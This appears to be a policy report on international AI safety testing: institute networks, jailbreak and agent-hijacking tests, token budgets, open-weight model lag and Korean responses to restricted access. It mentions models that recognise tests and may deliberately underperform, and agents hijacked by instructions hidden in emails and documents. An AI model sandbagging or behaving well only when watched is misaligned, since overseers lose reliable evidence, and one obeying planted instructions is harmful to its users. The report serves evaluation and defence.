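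The change also narrowed the work to how tests are run, which governments can agree on even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. The members presented their first guide to good practice in Seoul in 2026, at a meeting held alongside a large machine learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide is for independent evaluators. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs, and report settings and scoring rules so that others can compare results.

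Members have also written separately on questions the guide leaves open. The Singaporean institute discusses how to test a whole product instead of the model alone, since customers use the model with its filters and tools. When time, computing power and access are short, the French institute recommends first deciding which results would change somebody's decision, then starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. This helps an institute that gets a model a few days before launch. The network plans to focus next on AI agents.

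### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint exercises to find out why the same model gets different results when different testers evaluate it. For the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They measured its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made up facts that were missing from a text it had been given. Small differences in method affected the scores. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission, but they also got no practice in testing an unreleased model.

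In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the network's paper on the exercise, reports that testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, and the AI judge was more reliable in some cases than in others.

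An unreliable judge can reverse a finding. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Telugu. A judge that catches 95% of the unsafe English answers and 70% of the unsafe Telugu ones, and never flags a safe answer, will report rates of 9.5% and 7%, so the model will look safer in Telugu only because the judge misses more there. Human reviewers can correct this, but checking the answers to 6,000 prompts is already a lot of reading, and a model that works for hours produces far more text than a chatbot's reply.

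The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on hacking. The testers used public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models, and focused on problems with testing methods rather than on ranking the models. Agents are harder to compare because a tester has to choose their tools, how many attempts they get and when to stop them. These choices can change the result, as the limit on turns did in OpenAI's test of exploit writing.

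### Why countries do not accept each other's results

The network's members have not agreed to accept one another's test results. For ordinary computer products such as firewalls and smart cards, about thirty countries, including all six discussed here, do accept one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria arrangement. A laboratory tests a fixed version of the product against published requirements, so any member can see what the certificate means.

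Frontier models lack most of what makes that arrangement work. Governments have no common pass mark for them, and a developer may change a model's safeguards several times after the test. Much of the evidence is also secret. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods as fully as they can but withhold sensitive details about weapons, hacking and jailbreaks. This is sensible, but a second country would then have to trust a score it could not reproduce. Such trust seems premature, given the results of the joint tests and the conflicting scores that CAISI and AISI once gave OpenAI's o1.

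Most members also have no legal decision to base on a foreign test result. Canada, for example, does not license models, so it could not use a British test to grant a licence. The European Commission does make binding decisions, but it has to defend them in court and would want evidence that its own staff could explain. An agreement to accept foreign results would most help developers, who could otherwise face ten institutes asking for the same access, and small institutes, which could spend their time on local languages instead of repeating American hacking tests.

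### Mythos reaches Seoul

Existing international agreements do not give governments a right to use a restricted model. In 2023, Japan used its G7 presidency to secure a voluntary code of conduct that asks developers to test their models before release. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, leading developers made further voluntary commitments, including better evaluation in more languages.

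The Indian summit did lead to one agreement that was more practical. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, there and discussed cooperation on safety. In early June Anthropic admitted a small number of South Korean organisations to Project Glasswing, including SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Nam (2026) reported in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* that the US order of 12 June cut them off within days. South Korea's science ministry was checking the facts and discussing a response with the president's national security office.

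The ministry still signed a memorandum with Anthropic and announced it on 18 June, the sixth day of the shutdown. The two sides agreed to study how AI affects cyberattacks and defence, test models for misuse in Korean, attack AI agents to find their weaknesses, and share information about threats, including those to banks. *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대* (김, 2026) traces the memorandum to the talks in India. But while the order stood, Anthropic could not lawfully let the institute's South Korean staff use either of its newest models.

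South Korean experts drew different lessons from the episode. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, expected Washington to reserve access for trusted countries with very strict security, and wanted South Korea to earn that status through its strength in chip manufacturing, on which every advanced model depends. That dependence gives Seoul some influence, though withholding chips would hurt its largest exporters. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wanted the country to keep cooperating with other countries while building its own capabilities.

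### Planning for the next shutdown

The United States lifted the controls on 30 June, but on 16 July South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, still told ministers to assume that the country would lose access to Mythos and to prepare for it. He compared relying on the model to having someone else guard your front gate, because a guard in a bad mood might fling it open and walk off. *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (서, 2026) reported his remarks.

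The government planned to train a domestic model intensively on security data before the end of 2026, and later to build one as strong as Mythos. While asking for funding, Bae said that each company in the national AI project was receiving 753 of Nvidia's B200 chips and that around 10,000, about thirteen times as many, would be enough to match Mythos. The security model is meant for the public sector (Lee, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, 2026). In September the government chose a group led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, to develop it (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026).

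Lim warned in June that replacing the leading foreign models would be extremely difficult, and the July tests of Kimi K3 support this. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is one of China's strongest, but the model fell well short of the best American ones. South Korean defenders could run an open-weight model on their own servers, where no foreign government could switch it off. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an agency that protects government networks would find it hard to choose one.

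While Anthropic's export ban was still in force, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the Beijing security company 360 each launched a model that they presented as an alternative to Anthropic's, according to Constantin (2026) in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. The Japanese government, with Mythos in mind, drafted a revision of its national AI plan six months after adopting it. The draft calls for closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Japanese banks kept buying from abroad, and by August they were working with Google and Anthropic to defend their systems, according to Amari (2026) in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*.

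Much less is known about the other four countries. Anthropic did not name most of Glasswing's foreign members, so outsiders cannot tell whether Canadian, Australian, Indian or Singaporean organisations lost access too.

Lee's caution looked justified in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The United Kingdom's access also came into doubt that month, but in October it said it would keep testing American models early (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). None of the six governments appears to have announced a similar assurance. AISI has methods and equipment that American developers want, while the South Korean institute has so far offered mainly its knowledge of Korean. Testing Naver's model could give the institute more practice, and because Naver relies on government support, the institute should find it much easier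 to ask for a test before release.

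## What a test before release can miss

Even where the law lets officials examine a model fully, a test before release gives incomplete evidence. Testers have time for only a limited number of attempts, and the developer may change the model's safeguards after release. Restricting who may use a model also has limits, because developers of open-weight models catch up within months.

### Three hundred failed attacks

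Testers could try 300 times to get past a model's safeguards and fail every time, even if the true success rate were about 1%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. For p = 0.01 this is about 5%, so a safeguard that lets one attack in a hundred through would still pass the test one time in twenty. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the highest plausible success rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

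If 1% of attacks succeeded, a million attempts would produce 10,000 successes, and attackers can automate their attempts. Testers would need to see 300,000 attempts fail in a row before the highest plausible success rate fell to ten in a million.

Published tests are often small. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a set of 30 malicious hacking requests. A model that refused all 30 could still answer about one such request in ten. Testers can also miss abilities when samples are small. In July, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time, and a tester might then report that the model could not do it.

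The rule of three also holds only if real attacks resemble the ones in the test. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests, which all stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it refused none of the ten longer tasks in which CAISI had it develop exploits as an agent. The testers also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar events and documents it was reading. Publicly known attacks never worked. When an automated system devised attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American ones. Repeating the public attacks would not have revealed those differences.

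Safeguards can also change after launch. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, repeatedly tested models from ten developers with 542 biology prompts and reported the results in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Over a month in autumn, most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which probably helped biologists. A report written at launch would also have missed a change that let more dangerous answers through, so SecureBio now runs the test regularly.

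### The same model with a larger budget

Testers have to decide when to stop an agent that is still working. They usually set a token budget, which caps how much text the model can process on a task. In 2026 AISI found that the usual caps had made models look much weaker at hacking than they were.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models could complete much longer tasks when AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For models at the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend in progress over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

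A cap on the number of tokens an agent can use in a test cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and can use billions on a week's work. In AISI's tests, no model finished the 32-step corporate network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security firm Irregular, combined larger token budgets with a tool that let models keep track of more of their earlier work. About 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

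Criminals could afford the larger budget. Attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. In separate work on simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator. Testers pay more because they have to repeat many tasks many times. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

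Extra computing does not improve performance on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget, and METR's results suggest that performance on some software tasks levels off as well. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. Hacking is therefore one of the fields where a test that uses little computing is most likely to understate the danger.

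AISI now tests models at several token budgets and wants evaluators to publish the full curve of score against budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. A legal threshold, such as the secret pass mark in the American review, therefore means little unless officials also fix the budget, because the same model could score below the mark at 2.5 million tokens and above it at 50 million.

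A reassuring result can also go out of date. In a 2025 laboratory study by the research group Active Site, AI models gave novices little help with the practical work of virology. One explanation was that such work depends on skills people learn only through hands-on practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another in the participants' transcripts, which showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. The weakness of the 2025 models was therefore part of what had protected the public.

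### What testers can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what outside testers can learn from different kinds of access.

| Access | What testers can learn | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the protected model | Whether the attacks they try get through | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
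| Queries to a version without safeguards | A better estimate of the most the model can do | Abilities their prompts fail to draw out |
| Internals, with the ability to retrain the model | Hidden abilities and weaknesses that queries do not reveal | How safeguards and users will change after launch |
| Training records | Which dangerous subjects the model has probably learned | Whether it can put that knowledge to use |

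Testing only the public version of a model can miss weaknesses that appear when some safeguards are off. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, OpenAI gave SecureBio versions with full safeguards, with the biology classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every fully protected version refused the requests in one test about evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused them, so anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

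Testers can learn more with access to a model's internals than from its answers alone. If they can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, they can estimate how often it would produce a dangerous answer without waiting for one to appear. Retraining the model on a few chosen examples may reveal an ability that prompts did not. Testers rarely get this much access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals, source code and training data as "highly limited".

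Testers are also short of time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in April 2026 SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, about three working weeks later. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. A longer period causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so testers may end up with careful results on a version that nobody uses.

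Companies also have reasons to limit testers' access. A dishonest tester could use a model without safeguards to plan an attack, and one who works for several developers could carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by letting testers examine a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such tools exist, but some are slow and awkward to use on large models.

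### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good result may show only how a model behaves when it suspects it is being watched. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. A model that recognised a test of its abilities could also, in principle, deliberately underperform.

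A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. This mainly undermines good results, which a developer would use to justify a release. Misbehavior is still evidence of a problem, even if the model suspected a test. More realistic tests help, as does access to the model's reasoning and to full transcripts of the developer's own tests. None of these fully solves the problem, so officials also need evidence from how people use the model after its release.

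### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting access to a closed model helps only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In November, the research group Epoch AI found a similar lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

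The newest evidence concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June. On one simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show that either model is better. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42 and that Kimi refused none of the tasks.

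| Test in 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network, July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking and biology tasks, August | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" |
| Combined index of hacking ability, November | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Attacks on newer simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

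The figure for biology is the least precise. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

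The choice of tests also affects how far open models appear to lag in general ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can train for. AISI's hacking tasks are private, so the narrower gap there is less likely to come from training for the test.

The 30 days in the American order are short compared with these lags. Suppose the government gets a closed model on 1 September, the trusted partners get it on 1 October and the public gets it on 1 November. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent appears between 1 March and 1 June. The partners would then have five to eight months to find and repair flaws before attackers can run a comparable model without safeguards, and most of that time comes from the lag, not the review. A longer review would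 give ordinary defenders less time with the model, though it might also slow developers who train on American models' answers, since they could not start copying until the release.

Restricting a model still delays access to the newest abilities, though probably not for long. Uren (2026) was half right to argue, in a June newsletter on the website Lawfare, that the progress of open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 within five months, but by then the frontier had moved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards off, took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the December 2026 frontier during 2027.

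Open-weight models may also be cheap enough to offset some of the gap. AISI estimates that a full attempt on the older corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step, and DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

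### Repairs that show attackers the flaw

Even with a good head start, defenders can fail at the last stage, which is getting the fix to users. The Firefox browser's code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

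When defenders find and fix a flaw early, an attacker with a weaker, freely available model can use the published repair to work out how to attack systems that don't have it yet. Software makers can respond by shipping updates sooner after they publish a repair, but users still have to install them, which is slow in a hospital or a power station.

Developers of open-weight models can also give defenders some notice. Z.ai announced in August that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. Two weeks is too short to repair much of the world's software, but the delay came while Z.ai could still decide against releasing the weights, which a developer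 cannot take back once they are public.

### Internal use and theft

Most outside tests begin a few weeks before launch, when the developer's own staff may have been using the model for some time. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July had not yet been released. Outsiders could start sooner by testing the versions that developers save during training. But unfinished models can give misleading scores, and each extra round of testing takes up testers' time. For internal use, controls on what a model can access may matter more than another test.

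Testing a model's answers also reveals little about whether the developer can protect its weights. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could use it like an open-weight model, without waiting four to seven months for a comparable one to be released, and defenders might not know about the theft. Deeper testing can add to this risk. The EU's rules let officials demand the weights, and every additional copy needs protection. Even without a copy, testers who can examine a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it.

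A government office that has tested five developers' models may also know which jailbreaks work on each model and which requests the developers' classifiers miss. If that information leaked, attackers could use it until the companies fixed the flaws. Governments will probably hold more of it now that Anthropic has promised to report significant jailbreaks to American officials. AISI lost control of its agents in July, which showed that even a well-funded tester makes security mistakes. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that are ordinary in other industries, such as accounts that expire, access only to the information each tester needs, and logs of who opened which file.

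### Evidence that testing and delay helped

The best evidence for testing before release is that developers fixed weaknesses the testers found. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is an unusually clear example because the same test showed the weakness and then the improvement, before the public had the model. But the test does not show that the new refusals would withstand a determined attacker. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it wants its own staff and partners to find the serious ones first.

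The evidence for holding models back is more mixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's networks came out in November. Defenders therefore had about seven months before an attacker could download a comparable model. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws early in that period, and some of the repairs, such as those to Firefox, reached users.

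In October so many critical flaws came to light at once that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and takes this as a sign that "the system" was working, because more people were patching the internet. The disclosures also gave attackers new leads. Lambert mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but cautions that the industry was a frequent target long before these models existed.

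Nobody appears to have counted the attacks that early access prevented. A useful study would compare break-ins at organisations that installed the Glasswing repairs promptly with break-ins at similar organisations that did not. Researchers would need to know which repairs came from the project and when each organisation installed them, and most of that information is private.
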